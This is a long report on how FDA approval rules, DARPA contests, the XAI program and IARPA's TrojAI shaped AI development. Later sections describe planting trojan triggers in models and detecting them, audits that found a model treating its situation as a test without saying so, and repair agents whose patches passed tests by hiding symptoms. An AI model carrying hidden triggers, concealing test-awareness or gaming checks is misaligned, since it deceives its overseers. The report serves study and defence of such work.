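Approval rules may have favored narrow image classifiers. Each cleared program that reads scans can serve as a predicate for the next, and experts can usually agree in advance on whether a scan shows a bleed. Lee and Youn offer other reasons for radiology's lead, and they call these reasons plausible but not proven. Radiology adopted a standard digital image format in the 1980s and 1990s, decades before other specialties had anything similar. Its tasks were well defined, and scanner makers could add AI to equipment they already sold.

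The history fits these other reasons better. Before 2016, radiology had 15 of the 42 authorized AI devices and hematology had six, so both fields had possible predicates. From 2023 to 2025, radiology had 614 of 792 and hematology had five, so predicates alone do not make a specialty grow. Radiology's share rose from 36 percent before 2016 to 86 percent in 2020–2022, as deep learning greatly improved image analysis, while the three routes stayed much the same. The type of company also mattered, since radiology accounted for 93 percent of the AI devices from large, established makers but only 72 percent of those from start-ups, although both faced the same rules.

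Pathology is a useful comparison because it also involves classifying images. The FDA authorized one AI device for pathology from 2020 to 2022 and six in the next three years, as more laboratories began scanning their glass slides. A shortage of digital data would explain the late start, but approval rules may have contributed to that shortage, since the FDA did not authorize a slide-scanning system for primary diagnosis until 2017.

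The rules also affect which products appear on the list. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a device if they can independently review the basis for its advice. This exemption rewards interpretability, a property relevant to alignment, by removing the need for approval. However, it excludes software that analyzes medical images, so an image classifier needs authorization even if its output is well explained. Because some text-based advisory software can stay off the list, the list overstates radiology's share of medical AI.

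The approval system does more to explain why authorized models are narrow and fixed. Radiology departments have many written reports as well as scans, so a lack of data cannot be the main reason that no report-drafting system had been authorized by mid-2026. A report can be wrong in many ways, and no single measure, such as sensitivity, covers them all. The technology is also new, so some of the delay may be the time a first application takes. Without premarket review, hospitals would probably still have bought mostly image software, but its makers would have had less reason to keep it locked.

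### Clearance with little clinical testing

A 510(k) clearance shows that a device is equivalent to an earlier one, not that it helps patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers had tested only three of 1,357 authorized AI devices for effects on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. epocrates (2026) attributes the finding to an August 2026 study by Abulibdeh and colleagues. An earlier review of 691 devices, cited by IntuitionLabs, found that only 1.6 percent had data from a randomized trial and that makers eventually recalled 5.8 percent, mostly because of software defects.

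Some of the more than a thousand devices may not have needed trials of that kind. For software that measures a heart chamber, a comparison with expert measurements may be enough. But a triage tool is useful only if faster reading leads to better care, and the mammography results show how such an assumption can fail. Trials of AI devices are feasible. Lee and Youn cite randomized trials in which software helped doctors find more precancerous growths during colonoscopies, although finding more growths does not necessarily prevent deaths.

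The predicate system can carry a weak standard of evidence from one device to the next. If the first product of its type was cleared only on its accuracy on stored scans, its successors may not need stronger evidence. A demanding first review can raise the standard for later devices. When the maker of EyeArt, a competing product, sought clearance in 2020 with IDx-DR as the predicate, it too submitted a prospective clinical trial.

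## Races and contests with prizes, 2004 to 2025

Medical and aviation regulators judge products companies have already paid to develop. Prize contests also leave much of the development cost to the entrants, but the sponsor wants something nobody has built yet. The sponsor announces a task, a scoring method and a sum of money, and pays the teams that do best. As in the common task method, everyone faces the same test and may use any technique, but entrants must usually bring a complete machine that works on one particular day.

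### Demonstrations on a schedule

In the 1980s, DARPA tried to advance self-driving vehicles with a single main contractor and a schedule of public demonstrations. It gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month, $10.6 million contract for the Autonomous Land Vehicle, intended as an unmanned scout for the Army. A history by the Good Science Project describes the tests. In May 1985 the vehicle followed about 1,000 meters of empty road in about 1,000 seconds, slower than a person walks. That November it had to drive at 10 kilometers an hour, take a sharp curve and turn around at a junction. In 1986 it reached 20 kilometers an hour on a longer track with some obstacles.

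The vehicle passed these tests, but Martin Marietta knew the road and the date in advance. Changes in shadows or road surface could make the vehicle behave differently from day to day, so engineers adjusted the software for the coming event, sometimes starting six months ahead. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration roads but not in a parking lot. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to assemble for a demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones in late 1987 and canceled the program the following April. The milestones were probably not the only cause of the cancellation, because the Army had never wanted a robotic vehicle.

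DARPA had also paid Carnegie Mellon to build a cheaper test vehicle, NavLab. The first two vehicles had a budget of $1.2 million, while the first phase of Martin Marietta's work cost more than $13 million. NavLab had no yearly speed targets, so the university could try methods that were slow but promising. In 1988 a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau, described ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer from examples of roads paired with the correct steering direction. By 1990 it was ready for a highway. In 1995 a later system that combined ALVINN's approach with explicit models of the road steered a NavLab for 98 percent of a trip from Washington to San Diego.

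### Three races

For the Grand Challenge of March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to finish a desert course within ten hours, rather than appointing a main contractor. Teams received the unfamiliar route two hours before the start and could not intervene afterwards. No vehicle finished, so DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in 2005. The Urban Challenge of 2007 took place on the streets of a former air base, where vehicles had to obey California traffic law, park, and share the road with one another and with human drivers.

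| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | 7.4 miles (Sandstorm, Carnegie Mellon) |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | 6 hours 54 minutes (Stanley, Stanford) |
| November 2007 | 60 miles of streets | 11 | 6 | 4 hours 10 minutes (Boss, Carnegie Mellon) |

In 2005, all but one of the finalists got farther than the best vehicle had in 2004. Five finished the course, four of them within the time limit.

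Thrun's *Stanley* reports that DARPA defined the 2005 route with 2,935 waypoints, a corridor 3 to 30 meters wide, and speed limits from 5 to 50 miles per hour. Because the vehicles did not have to plan a route, the race mainly tested their ability to find the road at speed and avoid obstacles.

### How Stanley recognized drivable ground

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with laser scanners and a camera on its roof. The lasers measured the shape of the ground reliably but only to about 22 meters. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in two seconds. At 35 miles per hour, which the team expected to need in places, it takes only 1.4 seconds, too little time to react and brake. The camera could see much farther but could not measure the height of a rock. Stanley used the lasers to teach the camera:

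1. The lasers find a patch of flat, drivable ground just ahead.
2. The software locates the same patch in the camera image and groups its pixels into a few clusters of similar color.
3. It looks at the more distant ground and marks pixels as drivable if their colors are close to one of the clusters.
4. It repeats this as the car moves, adjusting old clusters and adding new ones.

If the camera found drivable ground for at least 40 meters, Stanley could go faster than 25 miles per hour. Otherwise it slowed to a speed that was safe with lasers alone. The lasers still determined where it steered, so the learned part mainly controlled speed.

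Developers could have stored the color of every stretch of road if they had known the course. A fixed rule such as "roads are gray" would fail on an unknown course when gravel gave way to red dirt, and two hours was too short to collect new examples and retrain. A system that learned while driving needed neither a fixed rule nor retraining beforehand.

However, the rules let teams prepare by hand. Carnegie Mellon had people spend the two hours checking the route against maps and aerial images and setting speeds along it. Its two vehicles finished only 11 and 20 minutes behind Stanley, and one had led the race before developing engine trouble. If DARPA had released the route at the starting line, learning would have had a larger advantage.

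### Identical robots and a government baseline

DARPA's Learning Applied to Ground Robots program (LAGR), which began in 2004, gave every team identical robots, so no team could win just by having a better engine. It was a research program with regular contests, and each team received $2 million to $3 million in funding. Its manager, Larry Jackel, had run the Bell Labs department where Yann LeCun developed convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. In 2004, Jackel argued in *Learning Navigation and Locomotion for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* that driving through truly complex terrain needed a leap in performance. Off-road speed in such terrain had only doubled over the previous decade.

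Each month the teams sent their code to DARPA, whose staff loaded it onto a robot and ran it on a new course of about 100 meters. The robot had to reach a given location using stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views. It had no long-range lasers. It got three attempts, so it could use what it had learned on the first. DARPA also ran its own baseline software on the course and calculated

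score = team's average speed / baseline's average speed

A muddy or crowded course slowed both programs, so the ratio allowed a rough comparison between months. To enter the second phase, a team had to beat the baseline by 10 percent on two of three final tests. DARPA set this low so that teams could try risky methods that were still being developed. All eight teams passed, with scores from 1.2 to 2.2. The target for the second phase was 3. Because the threshold was fixed, one team's success did not threaten another's funding, which made teams more willing to share code. According to NIST's *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)*, DARPA also suggested in the second phase that every team give NIST its best algorithms for a combined effort.

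LeCun's group at New York University wanted the robot to see farther. According to the group's project page, stereo becomes inaccurate beyond 7 to 10 meters, so a robot may drive into a dead end that a person would see from a distance. Like Stanley, the group's software used a reliable short-range sensor to train a long-range one, but it learned much more than color.

Stereo vision first labeled nearby parts of the image as ground or obstacle. The software then rescaled strips of the image so that a bush looked the same size at 8 meters as at 30. A convolutional network, trained beforehand, turned each small window of the image into 100 numbers describing its appearance. During the drive, a simple classifier learned from the stereo labels which numbers indicated an obstacle, and used them to classify distant windows. An early version without the convolutional network could classify terrain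 up to 35 meters away, but it took so long that the robot hit things nearby, so the group added a fast stereo system for the nearest 5 meters. Hadsell, Ben and colleagues (2009), in *Learning long‐range vision for autonomous off‐road driving*, report that the final method classified complex terrain as far as the horizon.

The speed score did not clearly reward learned vision. The group's first system used ordinary stereo without it, yet was 2.5 times as fast as the baseline and led all the teams in March 2006. According to LeCun in Scientific American's *No Directions Required*, the best systems were still only about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline when the program ended. The courses had changed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the best systems apparently missed the target of three times the baseline speed.

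A more specific test at the end did measure long-range vision. DARPA placed the goal behind a dead end made of plastic barriers, so a robot that saw the barriers early could go around them. Many teams' robots drove into the dead end, but most had mapped the barriers after two runs and avoided them on the third. *Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal* (Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues, 2009) reports that a system from the research institute SRI won the final blind tests. The system relied mainly on stereo vision but also learned about terrain as it drove.

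LAGR therefore funded work on convolutional networks and gave them a demanding application, but it did not show that they were the best choice. They did not need the program to survive, since banks had used them to read checks in the 1990s. LAGR's clearest lasting effect may have been on the people who worked on it. Raia Hadsell and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who worked on the New York system, later took senior positions at Google DeepMind. Their colleague Urs Muller later led work at Nvidia on cars that steer with convolutional networks.

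### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, was a contest to build software that could find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. It used real open-source projects, into which the organizers inserted most of the flaws, whereas the earlier Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016 used simplified programs written for the event. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code, scores and records of the seven finalists.

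| Submission | Points | What it had to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw | 1 to 2 | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A repair that keeps the program working |
| Assessment | 0.5 to 1 | A verdict on whether another tool's warning is valid |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | Correct links between findings about the same flaw |

The organizers set these values by how much of a developer's time each result would save or waste. An immediate submission of a proof, patch or assessment earned full points, and one at the deadline earned half. The organizers also multiplied each team's total on a challenge by a factor for accuracy. If *r* is the share of correct submissions, the factor was

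1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>

The scoring penalized teams lightly for a few wrong guesses and heavily for many. A team that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost no points, while one that was right 50 percent of the time lost 6 percent of its points and one that was right 20 percent of the time lost 41 percent. Theori, from the United States and South Korea, lost 16 points for wrong guesses and finished third, 9 points behind Trail of Bits, a small New York company.

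These rules gave teams a reason to combine language models with older tools. A model can point to suspicious code but may be wrong, and a proof earned points only if it made the program fail. Fuzzing, the main older technique, runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. It works poorly when an input triggers a flaw only if it meets strict conditions. For example, random changes will almost never produce a correctly compressed file that contains a particular phrase. A language model can read the code, work out the conditions and write a short script that creates the file.

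All seven teams ran fuzzers, and six used language models to write starting inputs for the fuzzers. Five also asked models for inputs that would trigger flaws directly, then passed these to the fuzzers, which could turn an input that narrowly failed into one that proved the flaw. To check patches, most systems rebuilt the program, tried the harmful input again and ran the project's own tests.

Zhang and colleagues tested fuzzing alone in laboratory conditions. It found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs, but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to language models. They did not test this explanation by running the finalists' systems without the models.

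The rules also favored commercial models. AI companies donated $50,000 in credits to each team, and the scoring gave no bonus for a cheap system. Two teams adapted open models to the task, but only one used them in the final.

### Results, costs and abandoned tools

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge lasted about 143 hours. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). In the 2024 semifinal, they found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Between the two rounds, language models improved and DARPA changed the rules. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could count, which penalized systems that were better at repair than discovery. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and Zhang and colleagues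 later put the number at 25.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, and a cost of about $152 per successful task. A task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. Dividing the total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each, which overstates what one team would spend because several teams often repaired the same flaw. However, neither figure includes two years of development.

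Some patches passed the automatic tests without fixing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two general-purpose repair agents and had experts check every patch that passed. The experts rejected 38 percent of one agent's patches and 46 percent of the other's. Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by capping the number of times a loop could run instead of fixing the reason it never ended. The contest's top two systems did better, with about 16 and 21 percent of their patches wrong.

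The rules required finalists to release their systems as open source, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). DARPA and its health counterpart added $1.4 million in prizes for putting the technology to use. But more than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* (2026) that all seven systems were largely unusable outside their original teams. Each depended on the contest's cloud service, which had shut down, and the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. The scoring had not rewarded easy installation. After Chin and colleagues adapted the winning system to run locally, it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them severe.

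By then, general models had become much better at the task themselves. In November 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a commercial model designed to find and patch flaws. AI companies had strong reasons to develop such models even without a contest. Zhang and colleagues think the finalists' methods of checking a model's work with other tools will remain useful.

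### Known techniques and rich entrants

Critics object that prizes reward teams for assembling known techniques, and the AI Cyber Challenge is good evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard methods would have placed in the top three if it had run reliably. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219, largely because its system kept working. Two rival systems may have failed because one large project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

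Martin Marietta had also combined known parts, but for a road it knew. Contestants who face an unfamiliar course or unseen code have to make the combination work more generally, which is often a hard problem. But a prize for the best result on one day suits methods that are nearly ready. LAGR's low threshold and repeated tests suited immature methods better, and DARPA paid the teams in advance.

Money clearly helps teams compete. The magazine feature *Say Hello to Stanley* describes how Volkswagen's research laboratory joined Stanford's team. Contest sponsors can reduce the advantage of better-funded teams by sharing the costs. DARPA awarded $2 million to each of the seven cyber finalists a year before the final (DARPA, 2024). The top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million (Trail of Bits, 2025). All seven finalists also had the same computing budget, and none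 used it up.

Small teams have done well under both arrangements. A group from a Louisiana insurance company with no background in robotics finished fourth in the 2005 race. One of the smallest teams in the cyber contest also came fourth, and AI wrote more than 90 percent of its system's code. But teams with equal computing budgets still need money for salaries, and Zhang and colleagues mention the risk of burnout over two years of changing rules. Of the 42 teams that entered the cyber contest, 35 did not reach the final.

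The strongest argument for the races is the people they attracted. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, had never considered building a self-driving car until he saw every entrant fail in DARPA's 2004 race. In 2009 he started Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, and recruited Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007. The field did not need a prize to exist, though, since NavLab had crossed the country a decade before Stanley's win.

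## DARPA pays for explainable models, 2015 to 2021

Speech tests and robot races did not score systems on whether people could understand them. By 2015 opaque neural networks were winning many such contests, and DARPA expected that they would be less useful to the military because they could not explain their decisions. According to XAITK, the website for the resulting software, the agency formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program that year and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Interpretability matters for alignment because people who can see why a system acts may notice when it is pursuing the wrong goal. The program was therefore an early, large test of whether a funder can get a property relevant to alignment by asking for it.

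### The 2016 call

The program manager, David Gunning, briefed applicants in August 2016. He wanted systems that stayed accurate and could also explain their decisions to end users, the people who depend on those decisions. The call for proposals had two technical areas. In the first, teams would build an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations. In the second, one team would summarize psychologists' theories of explanation and turn them into a computational model.

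DARPA expected to pay each development team between $800,000 and $2 million a year, and it chose 11 teams. At those rates, four years of development would have cost between $35 million and $88 million.

The teams could work on one or both of two challenge problems. In data analytics, a system picks out events of interest from large collections of video, images and text, and an analyst decides which results to report and which are false alarms. In autonomy, a system learns to control a simulated vehicle, such as a drone. An operator reviews what the system did and decides which missions to give it next.

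| Planned measure | What the testers wanted to know |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Do users rate the explanation as clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Do users understand the system and predict what it will do? |
| Task performance | Do users make better decisions with the explanation? |
| Trust | Do users rely on the system when they should, and only then? |

All four measures depend on people. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) argue that an explanation works only if it helps its users, though they admit that an automatic score would be convenient. The categories that teams used in the first phase did not include the optional measure of whether users could correct the system's errors.

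The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's evaluator, asked teams to compare four conditions: a standard opaque system, and the explainable system with no explanations, partial explanations and full explanations. In a hypothetical test, analysts might make 70 correct decisions out of 100 with the opaque system, 68 with the explainable system without explanations, and 74 with full explanations. Switching to the explainable model would lose two correct decisions and the explanations would add six, for a net gain of four.

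The design could show whether one team's explanations worked but not which team's worked best, because some teams tested them on video games and others on questions about photographs. Gunning had planned to move all the teams to common problems in the second phase. By 2019 the plan was for the developers and the evaluator to select the problems together.

### Three ways to explain a decision

In its call, DARPA let applicants choose their methods. It funded approaches including attribution maps, models that people can read directly, and simple models that approximate complicated ones.

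An attribution map colors each part of an image by its importance to the network's output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Take an invented network that looks at the brightness of two pixels:

score = 3*x*<sub>1</sub> − 2*x*<sub>2</sub>

The gradient is 3 for one pixel and −2 for the other, whatever the image. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's brightness gives that pixel's contribution to the image's score. If the brightnesses are 1 and 4, the contributions are 3 and −8, which add up to the score of −5.

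In a deep network, gradient maps often look like speckled noise. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by tracing influence backwards through the layers and setting negative values to zero on the way. Grad-CAM starts from the many feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer, each of which shows where one kind of pattern occurs in the image.

1. For each feature map, calculate how strongly it affects the score for "cat", averaged over all positions.
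2. Multiply each feature map by its average effect and add the results.
3. Set negative totals to zero, so that only regions supporting "cat" remain.

If a whisker pattern has an average effect of 0.8 and a grass pattern has −0.3, a spot with a whisker value of 2 and a grass value of 1 scores 1.3 and lights up. A spot with only grass scores below zero and stays dark. Gunning's November 2017 update lists Grad-CAM among the methods of a team led by the defense contractor Raytheon BBN. Two of the team's members, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, had helped develop Grad-CAM before the program began.

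The University of Texas at Dallas instead worked on models that are interpretable by design, including decision trees and related forms of probabilistic logic. A model that recognizes activities in cooking videos might contain the rule "if a hand holds a knife and the knife touches food, the activity is cutting, with probability 90 percent". A user can read the rule, see which part applied and correct it. Because the model consists of these rules, they cannot misrepresent how it works. However, the system still needs a way to detect the hands and knives in the video. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, built its interpretable graphs on features that a neural network had extracted, so part of the system stayed opaque.

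Texas A&M University used mimic learning, in which developers run a trained network on many inputs and train a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, to reproduce its outputs. Users then see the tree's reasons. If the tree agrees with the network in 95 cases out of 100, then in the other five it gives reasons for a decision the network didn't make. Its reasons can be wrong even when the two agree. For example, a network might flag a false news story because of the website's layout, while the tree cites an exaggerated headline that usually appears with that layout.

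### What the user studies found

*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), by Oregon State University's team, describes an experiment in which 124 people watched an AI player in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which part of the map the player would attack, and then saw what it did. One group received no explanations, another saw attribution maps, a third saw bars showing the player's expected rewards from each action, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone wrote down how they thought the player made its decisions, and the researchers graded the answers.

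Only the group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group with none. The bars helped people predict the next move more than the maps did, but accuracy varied widely between decisions in every group. No one showed signs of improving with practice. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed modest benefits.

The researchers suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the player because it had no coherent model of the game. They built a new player that predicted future game states, searched through possible moves, and displayed its search as a tree. In a study of 22 people, those who saw the tree made 48 statements about the player's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from those who saw a version without the predictions. This suggests that the tree gave people more to reason about, but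 the count does not show that they understood the player better.

In a later experiment, Dodge and colleagues adapted the US Army's after-action review into a set of questions, such as what the player should do next, what it did and why. All participants had the same explanations, but only some had the questions. They found more of the flaws in the player's reasoning than the other participants did, and raised fewer false alarms. The value of an explanation therefore depended partly on the procedure people followed when using it, which a comparison of algorithms would not measure.

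Matt Turek, who managed the program as it ended, summed it up in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He counts about 12,700 participants across the user studies, including 10,800 who took part unsupervised, for example through online work sites. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases, but they improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make users perform worse. Turek gives no effect sizes and does not name a winning approach.

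Explanations could also make a model more accurate, a benefit that did not depend on users. In its call, DARPA had assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which Gunning drew as a "notional" chart. Guided Zoom, a Berkeley technique, checks whether an image classifier is using the same kind of evidence it used in training, and revises the answer if not. Turek reports that it raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. The gains are small, but they show that work on explanation does not always reduce accuracy.

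### Random weights, similar maps

While the program was running, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and Berkeley tested whether attribution maps describe the network at all (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). They made a map from a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output down to the input. After each step they made a new map and compared it with the original. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change substantially.

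| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient; Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation; its combination with Grad-CAM | The map stays almost the same |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients (an average over scaled versions of the image) | The outline remains visible, but positive and negative contributions no longer match |

In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorized the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it would for a network that had learned to recognize digits. Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a map's appearance is a poor basis for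 judging it.

The result shows a weakness in scoring explanations by their effect on users. People could rate an outline of a truck as clear and useful even if it came from an edge detector. The outline might also help an analyst find trucks faster, which would improve task performance without revealing anything about the network. The result does not discredit the XAI program's methods as a group, since Grad-CAM passed.

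Asking people to predict the system's behavior is a better test, but if a system is usually right, people can often predict its answer by solving the task themselves. In one XAI study, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists example scans chosen to explain how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung. According to Turek, the radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer more accurately than they diagnosed the condition, so they had learned something about the algorithm itself.

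None of the evaluator's four conditions was equivalent to a placebo. Teams could have shown some users explanations taken from a randomized network. If those users had been just as satisfied and performed just as well, the benefit could not have come from information about the trained model. Carnegie Mellon University came closer to such a check by testing whether people could find a fault deliberately planted in a model. A person using the university's explanation tool did better than the automated systems available in September 2020. The work was done in collaboration with TrojAI, an IARPA program on hidden faults in trained models.

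### The case for the maps

Defenders of attribution maps replied that the randomization test can reject a good method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the original experiments mostly used images with one central object. A random network may respond to the object because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too, so similar maps for the two networks would be correct.

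Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained and random networks should differ. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so the method does depend on the model, at least in some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, and they worry that the test may be too easy to pass.

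Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show how easy it can be. A common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, includes the factor

(2*σ*<sub>AB</sub> + *C*) / (*σ*<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> + *C*)

Here *σ*<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> and *σ*<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> measure how much each map varies, *σ*<sub>AB</sub> measures whether they vary together, and *C* is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical maps. For two maps of unrelated noise, *σ*<sub>AB</sub> is zero and the factor is close to zero. Lower similarity gives a better score on the test, so pure noise gets an excellent score.

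Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random, because those layers cannot use a patch of lake if the untouched lower layers do not respond to it. In a test that blurred the regions each map marked as important and measured how the network's output changed, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods that had passed the randomization test. The argument about lower layers does less to explain why guided backpropagation's maps also kept their structure when the whole network was random.

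These replies are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomization test alone. They do not support relying on users' opinions, because both groups of defenders checked the maps against what the network did. Passing the test also became a selling point, as the title of *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows. Noise can pass too, so passing is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

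### The origins of current interpretability research

Much of today's work is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its internal computations. It did not come mainly from the XAI program. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah and a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020. Some of those researchers later continued the work at Anthropic. Olah chose the term to distinguish the work from attribution maps, which were attracting growing skepticism, partly because of the randomization results. This reaction against attribution maps, one of the methods DARPA funded, is the best-documented link between those methods and mechanistic interpretability.

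The new field grew outside the usual academic channels. Until mid-2023 its researchers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and charities concerned about catastrophic risks from AI gave it millions of dollars in grants. University researchers had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016 and had run their own popular workshop since 2018. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts, many of them complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods. The newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight.

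The XAI program funded some interpretability research. An MIT group on the Raytheon BBN team matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could list both as its reasons for identifying a bicycle. But the group had already published on object-detecting neurons in 2015. Interpretability research would very probably have developed without DARPA, since most of the important ideas came before the program or from people outside it. The large user studies seem less likely to have happened without the program, because they were expensive and gave developers no immediate advantage.

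Company laboratories have since become more practical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written reasoning may no longer reveal misbehavior. The team also helps investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems. Commercial interest is also strong. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

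Researchers still face the measurement problem that the randomization test exposed. Many use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model then describes each feature, and an automatic score measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to language models with up to about 7 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In many settings the scores were similar, especially for the larger models, but they did not capture a difference in the features. Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific words, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers.

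A newer method from Anthropic translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of the model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions for being understandable or true, so the researchers checked them with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model also did better with the tool than without it. Because the researchers knew what was wrong with that model, they could judge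 an explanation by whether it helped the agents find the fault, rather than by whether people found it convincing.

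## Programs against manipulated inputs and hidden behavior, 2019 to 2026

Two programs announced in 2019 dealt with attackers who try to make a model fail. DARPA's GARD covered adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to fool an ordinary model. IARPA's TrojAI covered trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in the model itself and that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Trojans matter for alignment because a model could also acquire hidden bad behavior by accident during training, and ordinary tests would miss it if they didn't include whatever triggers it.

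### What IARPA asked for

*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign". The trained program reads ordinary signs correctly but may misread a stop sign with a yellow square.

According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, the agency wanted software that could find hidden behavior in a completed system before anyone deployed it. Developers increasingly train on public data sets too large to check, or adapt models that strangers have published. IARPA therefore assumed that the user would have the finished model but no control over how it was made. Although this was a performance requirement, it largely ruled out methods that search the training data for tampering.

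The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of contests that began in 2020. For each round, the testers trained a new set of models, about half of them with trojans. They released some with the answers for practice and kept others back for a public leaderboard. In most rounds they also kept a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their software to the leaderboard models. Teams could submit software about every 12 hours, and NIST ran it without internet access or human help. By the end, the testers had built 19,264 models. Anyone could enter, but fewer outside researchers took part than the organizers had hoped.

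### Weight analysis

The four main contractors and their partners converged on two methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks a model's internal numbers, called weights, for traces of tampering without running the model. One technique, from the University of California, San Diego, adds up the weights that lead to each possible answer in the last layer. A trigger that sends every image to the same answer tends to leave that answer with large positive weights, because the model has to give it for an unusually wide range of images.

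Suppose a sign reader has five possible answers, with totals of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 5.6. Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap beside the suspicious value by the full range:

*Q* = (5.6 − 2.2) / (5.6 − 1.9) = 0.92

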